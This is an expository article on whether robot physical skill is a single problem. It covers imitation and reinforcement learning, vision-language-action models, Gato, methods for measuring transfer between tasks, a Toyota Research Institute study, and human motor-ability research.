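# Physical intelligence as a general capability: how learned skill transfers between tasks and whether it is a single problem

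## What robots learn, and the question of a single physical skill

In robotics, physical intelligence means the ability to act in the physical world, such as by picking things up, moving around and using tools. Researchers disagree about whether it is one ability or several. In people it looks like one, because an adult who can fold a shirt can nearly always climb stairs and sweep a floor too.

Folding laundry, climbing stairs and using hand tools are mostly jobs for different robots. In a San Francisco laundromat, robots from the company Weave fold customers' clothes, with remote staff stepping in when needed, according to Physical Intelligence (2026), the firm that supplies the robots' model. The humanoid in Skild AI's *One Model, Any Scenario* (2025) climbs fire escapes that were not in its training. The closest match to using a broom is using a knife in Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's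 Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), where a robot scoops up peanut butter and spreads it to make a sandwich. The folding and spreading robots, however, both run versions of one model, π0.6, with extra training for each job. The stair climber runs a different company's model. The question is whether folding, climbing and sweeping draw on know-how that a single model could learn once, or whether each skill has to be learned more or less separately.

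The phrase "physical intelligence" also has other uses. The roboticist Metin Sitti applies it to intelligence that resides in a body's materials and shape. For instance, a soft gripper that moulds itself around an egg solves part of the grasping problem without computation. The psychologist Howard Gardner included a "bodily-kinesthetic" intelligence among the several he attributed to people, meaning skill in controlling one's body and handling objects. Rus (2025), in *To Interact With the Real World AI Will Gain Physical Intelligence*, uses the phrase more broadly and includes a system that designs and 3D-prints small robots from a written prompt. The dispute over a single skill concerns what a trained model can do across many tasks and bodies.

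In the late 1980s, Hans Moravec and other computer scientists observed that it is easier to make a computer score well on intelligence tests than to give it the perception and movement of a small child. This is known as Moravec's paradox. Posa (2025), in *Physical Learning for Robotics*, still rates robots as less dexterous than a toddler, especially at handling objects. Physical skills that are hard for people can also be easier for robots than everyday ones. Speakers at a conference covered by Fortune (2025) warned that robots that do backflips often struggle with stairs or a glass of water.

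### What a policy takes in and puts out

A policy is the learned program that turns a robot's sensor readings into commands for its next movements. It runs in a loop, often issuing fifty commands a second. The commands have to suit the robot's embodiment, meaning its particular body, including its joints, sensors and size.

*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) describes a walking policy trained for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The policy's input is a fairly short list of numbers: the speed and rotation of the trunk, the direction of gravity, the position and speed of each joint, the policy's previous command, and 108 measurements of the height of the surrounding ground. The policy outputs a target position for every joint, and a PD controller, a simple feedback rule at the motors, supplies the torque that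 drives each joint toward its target. The input doesn't describe any objects because the task involves none.

Handling objects, or manipulation, requires richer input than locomotion, which covers walking and similar movement. The policy in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) takes up to four camera views, each with up to six frames of recent history, along with the joint positions and a written prompt such as an instruction to peel vegetables. It computes 50 future commands at once, called an "action chunk". The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 before switching to a new chunk, so at 50 commands a second its plan changes every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. One heavier pair of arms runs at 20 commands a second and goes correspondingly longer between plans. A PD controller also turns these commands into motion, so the two policies' outputs are similar in form, but their inputs and the way they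 learn differ a great deal.

### Learning by copying and learning by trial

*A roadmap for AI in robotics* (2025) singles out two main families of learning method in the field since the 1990s. In imitation learning the policy learns from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a task being done. A person can record them by steering the robot remotely (teleoperation), by guiding its arm by hand, or through motion capture, among other routes that *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) lists. The simplest version, behavioral cloning, treats the recordings as training data with right answers:

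$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\right]$$

$D$ is the set of recordings, $o$ an observation, $a$ the action the demonstrator took, and $\theta$ the adjustable numbers inside the policy $\pi$. Training changes $\theta$ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. A large part of the appeal is that nobody has to write down what a well-folded shirt is. Imitation is currently the primary way to teach manipulation, according to *KinetIQ Ascend*, an account by the robot maker Humanoid of its attempt to go beyond imitation.

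Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The policy acts, a formula scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The quantity to maximize is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $r$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the discount $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Learning this way on a physical robot is slow and breaks things, so researchers usually do it in simulation. Rudin and colleagues had thousands of copies of ANYmal walk at once on a single graphics processor. A copy that managed to cross its patch of terrain moved on to a harder one, with steps growing from 5 to 20 centimeters. The reward had nine terms, which mainly paid for matching a commanded speed and charged for jerky movement and collisions. Training took under four minutes for flat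 ground and twenty for rough ground, where earlier learned controllers for difficult terrain had needed between 12 and 120 hours. To prepare the policy for a real robot, the researchers varied the friction of the ground, added noise to the sensor readings and shoved the simulated robots every ten seconds.

Two-legged robots are less stable, but the recipe now works for them as well. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained full-body humanoid walking in that time on one graphics card, with fewer than ten reward terms where designers had often used more than twenty. A discount factor of 0.97 worked well for simple walking, which means that a reward a hundred steps ahead counted for about a twentieth of an immediate one. Walking on command therefore seems to need very little foresight. It does need a lot of practice, which simulation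 provides quickly. According to NVIDIA's *Simulation*, a humanoid on rough terrain gets about 27 minutes of experience per second of computing, or roughly 400 hours of walking in a quarter of an hour.

### Why the two fields grew apart

Reinforcement learning is associated with legs and imitation with hands for practical reasons, not mathematical ones. One company's attempt to use reinforcement learning for both illustrates several of these reasons. Menlo's *From walking to flipping* (2026) describes how the company taught its humanoid, Asimov, to walk by reinforcement learning, then tried to reuse the system to flip cartons on a moving conveyor belt. A reward for getting close to the carton produced a policy that stopped beside it and kept collecting the reward. After the engineers fixed this, the next policy shoved the carton over without gripping it, and the one after that dragged it slowly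 along the belt to keep earning reward for progress. The engineers reached eighteen reward terms without a clean flip.

Walking is easier to score than a flip. A gait repeats, and a reward for matching a commanded speed gives useful feedback at every step. A flip is a sequence of reaching, gripping, turning and letting go, and partial credit for any stage can teach the robot to stop there. Menlo got past this problem with rewards that switch off once a stage is complete, plus a small bonus for movement that resembled one teleoperated flip, so the training used a demonstration after all. As of August 2026, the flip worked only in simulation.

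Vision increases the computing resources needed for training. On flat ground a robot can walk using only joint sensors and a motion sensor, but it cannot flip a carton without knowing where the carton is. Rendering camera images during trial-and-error training uses memory that could otherwise run more simulated copies. Menlo ran 16,384 copies by giving the first policy the carton's exact position from the simulator, then trained a second policy to imitate the first using cameras.

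Contact between a hand and an object is hard to simulate, and soft materials such as cloth are harder still, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024), a survey of real-world results. Providing variety in training is a separate difficulty. *Dexterous Manipulation from Locomotion Perspective* notes that software can generate terrain from a few adjustable parameters, whereas training a dexterous hand relies on a large, fixed collection of objects. The 2024 survey judged four-legged walking mature, with several companies using reinforcement learning in their products. It found manipulation generally less mature, with few deployments outside controlled settings.

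Imitation has its own weakness, which matters more for legs than for hands. A policy that strays slightly from the demonstrated path encounters situations that no recording covers, responds badly, and strays further. Menlo's *Why we chose Reinforcement Learning to train our locomotion policy* gives this compounding of errors as the reason not to teach humanoids to walk by copying. An arm that mishandles a shirt on a table can usually try again, but a robot that has begun to topple has no time to do so.

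The division has since started to become less clear. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) argue that trial and error failed at manipulation largely because random exploration almost never reaches the useful situations. They instead start the simulated attempts in those situations, with the gripper reaching for the object, touching it or already holding it, or with the object almost in place. This let them use one reward formula and one set of training settings for tasks such as screwing a leg into a table, without demonstrations. Camera-based versions of the policies then worked on real robots with what the researchers call "non-trivial success rates". The method covers only rigid objects that have to end up in a specified position, so it does not apply to laundry.

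### Vision-language-action models

Many policies that aim at generality are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. One example is π0 (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024). It starts from a network of 3 billion parameters already trained on images and text from the web, so it has information about what a cup looks like but none about how to move an arm. The researchers added a smaller network, the "action expert", that produces the chunks of movement. It begins with random numbers and adjusts them in ten small steps until they form a plausible motion, a technique known as flow matching. The technique suits robots because people do the same task in different ways, and averaging two good motions can produce a bad one. If half of the demonstrators reach to the left of a glass and half to the right, the average motion may hit the glass.

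Training has two stages. Pretraining used over 10,000 hours of robot data, including 68 tasks on seven robot configurations, plus a public collection from 22 robots. Fine-tuning used a smaller, cleaner set of recordings for the specific task. Black and colleagues reason that clean recordings contain few mistakes and so teach the model little about recovering from them, while training only on messy recordings leads to sloppy work. π0.7 is instead trained on recordings of mixed quality with prompts that label speed, quality and mistakes, so that an operator can later request a fast, top-quality, error-free performance. Ai and colleagues report that the model does many dexterous tasks without fine-tuning.

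### One model or several

Two companies have made a single general model their goal. One of them, Physical Intelligence, says it is building "a model that will control any robot to do any task". Its paper *π0* (2024) argues for this approach based on the shortage of robot data. Language models could learn from the web, but robots have no comparable source, so teaching a new skill has required a large data collection effort for one robot and one application. The company argues that a generalist model would need only a little data from each, much as a person learns a new skill quickly by drawing on a lifetime of others. It also points to language processing, where general models outperformed specialized systems on the specialized systems' own tasks. It attributes Moravec's paradox to missing data as well, because people never write down how to move an arm to scrub a pan, so a model can't learn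 this from text. In the company's peanut-butter and sock-turning trials, a model pretrained on robot data succeeded 52 percent of the time on average after fine-tuning, with under nine hours of data for most tasks, while a model pretrained only on web data and fine-tuned in the same trials never succeeded.

Skild AI wants "a unified, omni-bodied brain to control any robot for any task". Its *Building the general-purpose robotic brain* (2025) compares robot models built on vision-language networks to a Potemkin village, because they contain many facts about the world but little information about action. Skild instead pretrains on large-scale simulation and internet video, because it thinks trillions of examples are necessary and that real robots cannot supply them. In its "one brain", a slower policy decides on manipulation and navigation, and a faster one turns those decisions into joint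 angles and torques.

Roboticists who expect separate solutions show it more in how they divide up the work than in what they say, although some state it outright. Rodney Brooks, for example, criticizes the idea that one humanoid should replace many special-purpose machines. The 2024 survey divides manipulation alone into four areas: picking and placing, contact-heavy work such as assembly, turning objects within the hand, and moving objects without grasping them. Experts typically choose a different kind of motor command for each problem. The survey calls combining these abilities in one agent an open challenge, and says that a robot that both moves about and handles things needs more than the two skills combined. Menlo's engineers similarly reused the learning algorithm, network size and learning rate from their walking project, but did not assume that the walking skill itself would transfer.

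A related, better-known debate is about where robots' competence comes from. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* recounts a May 2025 debate at a robotics conference in Atlanta over whether "data will solve robotics and automation". In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) argued for conventional engineering as a way to close the gap. Someone could believe that data will solve every robot task and still expect each task to need a new dataset and a new policy. The claim that physical skill is a single problem is also ambiguous, since it can mean one training method, one network, learning that transfers between skills, or abilities that rise and fall together.

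## Four meanings of "a single problem" and how to test them

Someone who calls physical skill a single problem could be making any of four claims. Each needs its own kind of test.

| Reading | Claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| One method | The same training recipe works for every skill, even if engineers run it separately for each one | Train a separate policy for each skill without changing the recipe |
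| One model | One network, with one set of weights, performs every skill | Run a single trained network on all the skills |
| One competence | Skills depend on shared know-how, so learning one helps with another | Add training on one skill and measure the change in the other |
| One factor | Individuals who are good at one skill tend to be good at the others | Score many people, or many policies, on many skills and check whether the scores rise and fall together |

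A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Engineers can use the same training method twice and get two networks with unrelated weights, so using one method does not necessarily produce one model. Menlo did roughly this for walking and carton flipping. According to *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022), the more common practice in reinforcement learning at the time was to keep the architecture and settings the same across tasks and train new weights for each.

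A single model can also contain many separate competences. For example, a network's first layers could identify the robot's task, then pass the camera images to one of a hundred sub-networks, each trained on one task's recordings and unconnected to the others. This model could fold laundry and open doors, but deleting the folding sub-network would not affect door opening, and adding more folding recordings would not improve door opening.

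Real networks may come closer to this than one would expect. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) developed a way to find which weights in a trained network carry out a particular function, and found that common types of network fail to reuse their sub-networks. Their work didn't involve robots, but it suggests that putting many tasks into one network doesn't guarantee that the tasks will share anything. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) distinguishes performing many tasks from sharing knowledge between them. It defines a generalist agent as one that performs diverse tasks, and adds that it should "ideally" also learn knowledge that transfers between them.

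Separate models can also share a competence. Suppose one laboratory trains a network to load dishes into a rack and another trains a network to plug in cables, with no data in common, and both networks learn the same way of predicting how an object will slide or tip when a finger presses on it. Researchers could detect this shared competence by starting the cable training from a copy of the dish network, which should then need fewer demonstrations than a network with random starting weights. The number of networks a company ships is therefore weak evidence about how much its robots' skills have in common.

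Finally, one competence does not imply one factor. Write a robot's score at handling objects as $c + h$ and its score at walking as $c + w$. Here $c$ is the contribution of shared know-how, while $h$ and $w$ are separate influences, such as the state of the gripper and of the legs. If $h$ and $w$ are independent and vary equally, the correlation between the two scores across a group of robots is

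$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c) + \mathrm{Var}(h)}$$

If a hundred robots have identical know-how, $c$ does not vary among them, so the correlation is zero however much both skills depend on $c$. Scores can also correlate without any shared know-how about movement, for example if some of the robots have bad cameras and so do worse at everything. Psychologists who use factor analysis to look for a general motor ability in people face the same ambiguity.

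Much of the practical interest is in the one-competence claim, because it predicts that a robot with many skills will learn the next one with little additional training.

### Gato, one network for 604 tasks

*A Generalist Agent* describes DeepMind's Gato, a well-known early example of one model that performs many tasks. A network of 1.2 billion parameters, with a single set of weights, played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. Reed and colleagues made this possible by converting words, image patches, button presses and joint readings into sequences of tokens, the units that a language model processes. Gato then learned by imitation to predict the next piece of text or the next action. Recordings of control tasks made up about 85 percent of the training mix, and text and images made up the rest. Most of these recordings came from specialist policies,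 each trained on its own task by reinforcement learning.

Different tasks can involve the same body and the same kind of observation, so each control test of Gato began with part of a successful demonstration to identify the task. On more than 450 of the 604 tasks, Gato got at least halfway from a random policy's score to the specialist's.

A network that merely recognized the task and switched could have produced the same results. Reed and colleagues also plotted the network's internal activity on eleven tasks. The activity formed a separate cluster for each task, and similar tasks had clusters near each other. This pattern fits switching and sharing about equally well.

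They tested transfer separately, using a smaller version of the network with 364 million parameters. They withheld four tasks from pretraining, then fine-tuned on a small number of demonstrations of each. They compared four starting points: pretraining on everything else, pretraining only on tasks from the same family, pretraining only on images and text with no control tasks, and no pretraining.

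The results varied by task. For swinging up a pole on a cart and for a simulated assembly job, pretraining on everything worked best and pretraining on the same family came second. Pretraining on only images and text made no difference for the pole and made assembly worse. In a 3D game about collecting apples in the right order, pretraining on the same family was enough to approach the maximum score. Pretraining on images and text also helped, possibly because the game's pictures look fairly natural. In an Atari boxing game, the network without pretraining seemed to do better than the others.

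In simulated block stacking, pretraining on stacking data alone gave the best results overall, ahead of pretraining on everything, which gives little support to the idea that broader training is better. A real-robot test looks much more favorable, though the new task was only a short step from the old one. Gato's pretraining already included the robot arm and stacking, but all the stacking recordings showed a red block going onto a blue one. The researchers fine-tuned Gato on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes to collect. It succeeded 60 percent of the time, while a policy trained from scratch on those demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts. That gap is far too large to be chance, but pretraining may not account for all of it, because Gato's fine-tuning also mixed in simulated demonstrations of the new task.

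Training on many kinds of tasks may also have made Gato worse at Atari games. A network of the same size and design, trained only on Atari, beat the average human at 44 games, while Gato did so at 23. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger Gato might close the gap, but they had kept it small enough to control a robot arm in real time. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) argues that Gato's approach depends on patterns in the data that generalize across tasks. The results on the withheld tasks suggest that such patterns connected some of Gato's skills but not others.

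### Measuring transfer

Transfer from task A to task B is the difference that training on A makes to performance on B:

$$T_{A \to B} = S_B(A + B) - S_B(B)$$

$S_B(A+B)$ is the success rate on B after training on both tasks, and $S_B(B)$ is the success rate on B after training on B alone. The data for B, the network's architecture and the amount of computing must be the same in both cases. If a policy plugs in cables 55 percent of the time after training on cables alone, and 70 percent of the time after training on cables and dishes, transfer from dishes to cables is 15 percentage points. A negative number means adding the dishes training made the policy worse at plugging in cables.

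Researchers can hold computing fixed in two ways. They can make both training runs equally long, which leaves the run with two tasks less time for B, or they can spend the same time on B in both runs, which makes the run with two tasks longer overall. Either choice is defensible, but the two can give different answers, so researchers need to state which one they made.

Percentage points also have a problem as a unit. A policy that already succeeds every time has no room to improve, whatever it learns from other tasks. The alternative is to count the data that pretraining saves:

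$$D_{\text{saved}}(s) = D_{\text{scratch}}(s) - D_{\text{pretrained}}(s)$$

Here $s$ is a chosen success rate, and each $D$ is the number of demonstrations of B that a policy needs to reach it. Suppose a policy trained from scratch needs 200 demonstrations to reach 70 percent, and a pretrained policy needs 50. Pretraining then saves 150 demonstrations, or seven and a half hours of teleoperation if each takes three minutes to record. As a ratio, the saving is four times less data. The result can change with the success rate chosen, and it is undefined if the policy trained from scratch never reaches that rate.

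Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) used this approach for language models in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. They asked how much data a model trained from scratch would need to predict text as well as a pretrained model of the same size. Pretraining effectively multiplied the amount of fine-tuning data.

There may be a limit to how far data on other tasks can replace data on the target task. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) models this with a formula for the prediction error $L$ after pretraining on an amount of data $p$ and fine-tuning on an amount $f$:

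$$L(p, f) = \left(k\,p^{-\alpha} + G\right) f^{-\beta} + E$$

$E$ is the error that no amount of data can remove, and $k$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results. As pretraining data grows without limit, the term $k\,p^{-\alpha}$ shrinks to zero, but $G$, the "transfer gap", remains. If $G$ is zero, enough pretraining makes fine-tuning data almost unnecessary. If $G$ is large, the target task involves something that a model can't learn from the pretraining data. The experiments used a language model, so the fitted numbers aren't evidence about robots, and the study acknowledges that another formula might fit better. Still, the formula helps make the one-competence claim more precise, since the claim can be true to different degrees. For example, learning to load dishes could greatly reduce the number of cable demonstrations needed and still leave a large gap.

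Transfer can run in one direction only. This can happen when one task contains another. A robot has to grasp a pen before inserting it into a holder, so demonstrations of insertion also teach grasping, but demonstrations of grasping end before insertion begins. It can also happen when one task has much more data. Ten thousand demonstrations of task A may help a policy that has only 50 demonstrations of task B, but those 50 will add little to a policy trained on A. Hernandez and colleagues treat the closeness of two datasets as dependent on direction.

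A third reason is how good the policy is to begin with. *When Does Legacy Data Start to Help?* (2026) tests two hardware versions of a two-armed robot, the newer with different cameras and a different gripper. Training on recordings from both versions raised the older robot's success at inserting a flower from 50 to 78.3 percent, while the newer robot stayed at 10 percent. In another comparison, flower insertion rose from 23.3 to 86.7 percent. Across the experiments, added data made no measurable difference when a policy was very weak, helped a lot in the middle range, and helped less near the ceiling. A single measurement of zero transfer may therefore reflect a weak starting policy, and is poor evidence that two skills have nothing in common.

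### Other explanations for a gain

Even a large, well-measured gain does not show that the robot has learned something general about movement.

Training on A may have improved the robot's vision, for example by making it better at finding a mug on a cluttered table. To rule this out, researchers can give two policies the same images and vary only what they learn about movement. *Translation as a Bridging Action* (2026) comes close to this with policies that learn from human and robot recordings together. One version also learns to predict how the robot's wrist moves through space, a target chosen to connect the human and robot data. Both versions had the same pretraining on human data, but success fell from 38.3 to 12.5 percent without that target, so better vision is unlikely to explain the difference. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026)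 uses the robot's mistakes to tell the two explanations apart. Adding human video has probably improved the robot's movement if it mostly corrects small local errors, whereas coarser improvements suggest better vision.

A second possibility is that a VLA seems to generalize from A to B but is drawing on its web pretraining. The control starts both policies from the same web-pretrained network and gives only one of them the robot data for A. Physical Intelligence's peanut-butter and sock-turning trials included this kind of comparison, and web pretraining alone was not enough in those trials.

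*A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared 89 policies trained on different mixtures of data. The most useful additions all paired images with language: general questions and answers about pictures, written descriptions of robot recordings, and written descriptions of human videos. Recordings from other robots also helped, but less. The gains appeared on unseen tasks, in unfamiliar-looking scenes, and in following instructions. No type of added data significantly changed success on tasks the policy had already practiced in familiar conditions. I wouldn't attribute all of this to language, but a good part of what looks like general physical skill in these policies may be the ability to recognize objects and understand requests.

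Training on more data of any kind can also help, even if the data has no connection to the task. The control for this is to replace A with irrelevant data and keep the computing equal. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is a striking example, because earlier work had found that pretraining on Wikipedia improved policies for simulated walking and running. The researchers pretrained the same kind of network on meaningless sequences from a random process with 100 states. Averaged over 12 datasets, with 20 training runs on each, the scores were:

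| Pretraining | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia | 69.9 |
| Random sequences | 73.6 |

The random sequences contained no information about bodies or the world, so the improvement can't have come from know-how of any sort. Pretraining may simply have made the weights easier to train.

Lin and colleagues ran into a similar problem with human video. They used a separate model to turn the changes between video frames into codes that stand for movements, then pretrained policies to predict the codes. This improved performance on unseen tasks, but they suspected that the benefit came from "increased computation rather than genuine knowledge transfer", so they repeated the comparison with policies that already had plenty of robot data and training. The pretraining then made no difference. It did help when robot data was scarce, so human video may still partly substitute for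 robot data.

The effect of the amount of data can be hard to separate from the effect of its variety. *HOC2R* (2026), which uses hand-object contact to transfer human movements to robots, increased the number of training tasks from 5 to 20. One accuracy score rose from 44.2 to 50 percent on familiar kinds of data but fell from 32.8 to 24.8 percent on an outside test set. The paper does not conclude that less data is better, because the training sets differed in both size and content and each was used for only one training run. Varying the mix of tasks while keeping the total amount of data constant would separate the two effects.

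The last problem is hidden overlap, where the training data already contains something very close to the test. "Unseen" can mean several things. Lin and colleagues use it for skills that are absent from the training data, although the same objects and settings appear there. Some of their unseen tasks recombine familiar parts, such as putting object A on object D after training on putting A on C and B on D. This is a reasonable test of recombination but a poor test of whether a robot can handle entirely new objects. Researchers can reduce the risk of overlap by withholding whole families of tasks. They can also search the training data for anything similar to the test, remove it and retrain, as Ai and colleagues did with π0.7.

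### How many trials are enough

Trials on real robots are slow, so researchers often run only a few, and the resulting success rates are much less precise than they look. Suppose a policy succeeds in 16 of 20 trials. If every possible success rate $r$ was equally plausible beforehand, its plausibility after the trials is proportional to

$$r^{16}(1 - r)^{4}$$

The middle 95 percent of this distribution runs from about 58 to 92 percent, so the policy might fail as much as 42 percent of the time or as little as 8 percent. The Clopper-Pearson method, a common alternative, gives a slightly wider interval of 56 to 94 percent.

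Researchers measure transfer as the difference between two such success rates, and that difference is more uncertain than either rate alone. Suppose a second policy, without the pretraining, succeeds in 12 of 20 trials. The apparent gain from pretraining is 20 percentage points. But if the policies were equally good and had 28 successes in 40 trials between them, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 30 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true improvement from 70 to 80 percent, researchers would need roughly 290 trials of each policy.

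Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute make this point in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). They note that the interval is generally still 20 to 30 percentage points wide with 50 trials, and warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise.

More trials show how well one trained network performs, but not how much performance varies between training runs. Training is partly random, so a second run on the same data could produce a better or worse network. Measuring this variation requires training several times, which takes little computing for a simulated walker and a great deal for a large robot model. Barreiros and colleagues did not do this either, and list it as an important limitation of their results.

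### The Toyota Research Institute study

Their study is nonetheless one of the more careful measurements of transfer between manipulation tasks. Its "large behavior models" are policies pretrained on many tasks at once, using almost 1,700 hours of data. Teleoperation of the institute's two-armed robots supplied 468 hours, teleoperation in simulation 45, people using handheld devices 32, and outside collections about 1,150. The institute's own data covered 532 tasks. For each test task, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the pretrained policy and compared it with a policy of the same architecture trained only on that task.

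The people running the real-robot tests did not know which policy was in control. They tried every policy on the same starting arrangement, in random order, and used a camera overlay to reset the objects each time. Each policy had 50 trials per real task in each condition and about 200 per simulated task, totaling 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones. Other staff rechecked about 27 percent of the real evaluations, including some from earlier rounds, and disagreed about success in 2.3 percent of cases.

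The researchers reported that, overall, pretraining cut the data needed for new tasks by a factor of three to five. On five long simulated kitchen tasks, from a setting entirely absent from pretraining, the fine-tuned policy needed less than 30 percent of the data that a policy trained from scratch needed for similar performance. On a real task, setting a breakfast table, a policy fine-tuned on 15 percent of the demonstrations got further than a policy trained from scratch on all of them. The full set contained 229 demonstrations, according to the researchers' published trial data (2026), and 15 percent of that is about 34, so pretraining replaced at least 195 demonstrations on this task.

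These figures leave out the data used for pretraining. The institute's own share contained 64,262 demonstrations, and it would take about 330 tasks with savings like the breakfast table's to offset that number. This estimate is rough because demonstrations differ in length, but it shows why the approach makes most sense for someone who wants a robot to learn many tasks.

The breakfast-table comparison measures how many steps the robot completed, because the policy trained from scratch never finished the task. Across five new real-world tasks, the fine-tuned policies had significantly higher success rates on only two, but completed significantly more of the steps on four.

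Pretraining helped most when conditions changed. Of 16 simulated tasks that were part of the pretraining data, the fine-tuned policy was significantly better than the single-task policy on three in familiar conditions, and on ten when the researchers changed things like the lighting, textures and camera positions. It was significantly worse on one task in each condition. In familiar conditions, that task was turning a cup upside down, and the robot failed to move from its starting position in 89 of 200 trials.

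The study gives less support to the one-model claim. Without fine-tuning, a single pretrained network could do many tasks, but it did not consistently beat policies trained on one task each, and it did worse than them on the real robot in familiar conditions. The researchers think this was partly because the network did not follow language instructions well enough. They later found that a coding error had scaled some pretraining data incorrectly. A smaller simulated check suggested that the error made little difference in familiar conditions but hurt performance in changed ones.

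Web knowledge probably doesn't explain a gain by the fine-tuned policies over the single-task ones, because both used the same architecture, built around image and language components pretrained on captioned pictures. Extra computing is harder to rule out. For real tasks, the single-task policies trained for 100,000 steps and the fine-tuned ones for 30,000, but fine-tuning followed 48,000 steps of pretraining, each of which used eight times as many examples. In total, the fine-tuned policies processed about four times as many examples as the single-task ones, although fewer than a third as many during fine-tuning.

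The main comparisons also do not separate better movement from better vision. Better vision could easily account for much of the improvement in changed lighting and with new textures. It is less likely to explain the savings on long, unfamiliar tasks, since those tests also took place in familiar conditions.

The researchers also varied the amount of pretraining, using a quarter, half, or all of the institute's tasks, or all of them plus the outside data. With only 15 percent of the fine-tuning data, each increase significantly improved performance on the five simulated kitchen tasks. With more fine-tuning data, the smaller pretraining sets were sometimes good enough. One would expect this pattern if the tasks share know-how, but variety and quantity increased together, so the experiment cannot show which was responsible.

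## Whether people have one general motor ability

People often call someone who picks up any sport quickly a natural athlete. In the 1920s and 1930s, researchers tried to measure this quality. Hands, McIntyre and Parker (2018), in *The General Motor Ability Hypothesis*, describe how David Brace and Charles McCloy looked for a single ability that would predict both general athletic achievement and how easily a person learns new movements. McCloy called the capacity to learn new motor skills "motor educability" and thought a test could measure it. Of the four readings of "a single problem", general motor ability is closest to the one-factor reading.

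### Henry's specificity hypothesis

If people have one general motor ability, their scores on different movement tasks should correlate. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. In 1930 Robert Seashore tested 50 adults on eight fine motor skills and found an average correlation of only about 0.25. Two sets of scores with that correlation share about 6 percent of their variation (0.25 squared).

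Franklin Henry based a rival theory, the specificity hypothesis, on low correlations like this. In 1961 he compared how quickly people react to a signal with how quickly they then move, and found a correlation of almost zero. He concluded that each task depends on its own set of abilities, and that even coordination and agility are specific to particular tasks. On this view, a good all-round athlete has many separate abilities.

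Performance on tasks that sound alike can also be only weakly related. Drowatzky and Zuccato compared six balance tasks in 1967 and found correlations between 0.03 and 0.31, according to *What is Trained Develops! Theoretical Perspective on Skill Learning*. *Further evidence against eye–hand coordination as a general ability* (2018) reports no common ability behind performance on several devices sold for training eye–hand coordination.

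More recently, in *High intra-task and low inter-task correlations of motor skills in humans* (2022), Kasuga, Heming and colleagues used a robotic frame to record arm movements precisely as 25 young adults did five tasks: reaching for targets, hitting falling balls, balancing a virtual ball on a bar held in both hands, moving rapidly back and forth, and tracking a moving dot. They took 76 measurements of each person. Within each task, 16 to 53 percent of the pairs of measurements were significantly correlated, compared with 2.7 to 4.4 percent of pairs from different tasks.

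These percentages make the tasks look more separate than they may be. With only 25 people and thousands of pairs to check, the weakest correlation that counted as significant was 0.53. Most correlations the size of Seashore's average would have gone undetected.

Unreliable tests also lower correlations. If a person's score changes from one attempt to the next, it can't correlate very well with anything else. The usual correction is

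$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_1 R_2}}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two tests, roughly how well each agrees with a repeat of itself. If both are 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.42. Many of the measurements by Kasuga and colleagues had a repeatability below 0.7, so this matters in practice. But noise can't explain everything. When the researchers grouped all the test sessions by similarity, 16 of the 25 people had their two sessions placed side by side, which suggests that individuals have fairly stable patterns of strengths and weaknesses.

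### Fleishman's abilities and factor analysis

Edwin Fleishman, whose work ran from the 1950s to the 1980s, took a position between one general ability and a separate ability for every task. He identified 11 psychomotor abilities, such as control precision and coordinating several limbs, and nine physical proficiency abilities, such as static strength and flexibility. Each ability contributes to a number of tasks. He derived this list using factor analysis, which looks for a small number of unobserved variables, or factors, that could account for a table of correlations.

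A small invented example shows how it works. Suppose many people do two tasks with their hands and two with their legs, and their scores correlate like this:

| | Placing pegs | Tracing | Balancing | Hopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing pegs | 1 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Tracing | 0.64 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Balancing | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Hopping | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 1 |

If a single ability explained the whole table, each task would have one number, its loading $\lambda$, for how strongly it depends on that ability. The correlation between tasks $i$ and $j$ would be

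$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

The pegs–tracing correlation times the balancing–hopping correlation would then equal the pegs–balancing correlation times the tracing–hopping correlation, because both products contain the same four loadings. In the table, the products are 0.41 and 0.03, so a single factor doesn't fit these correlations.

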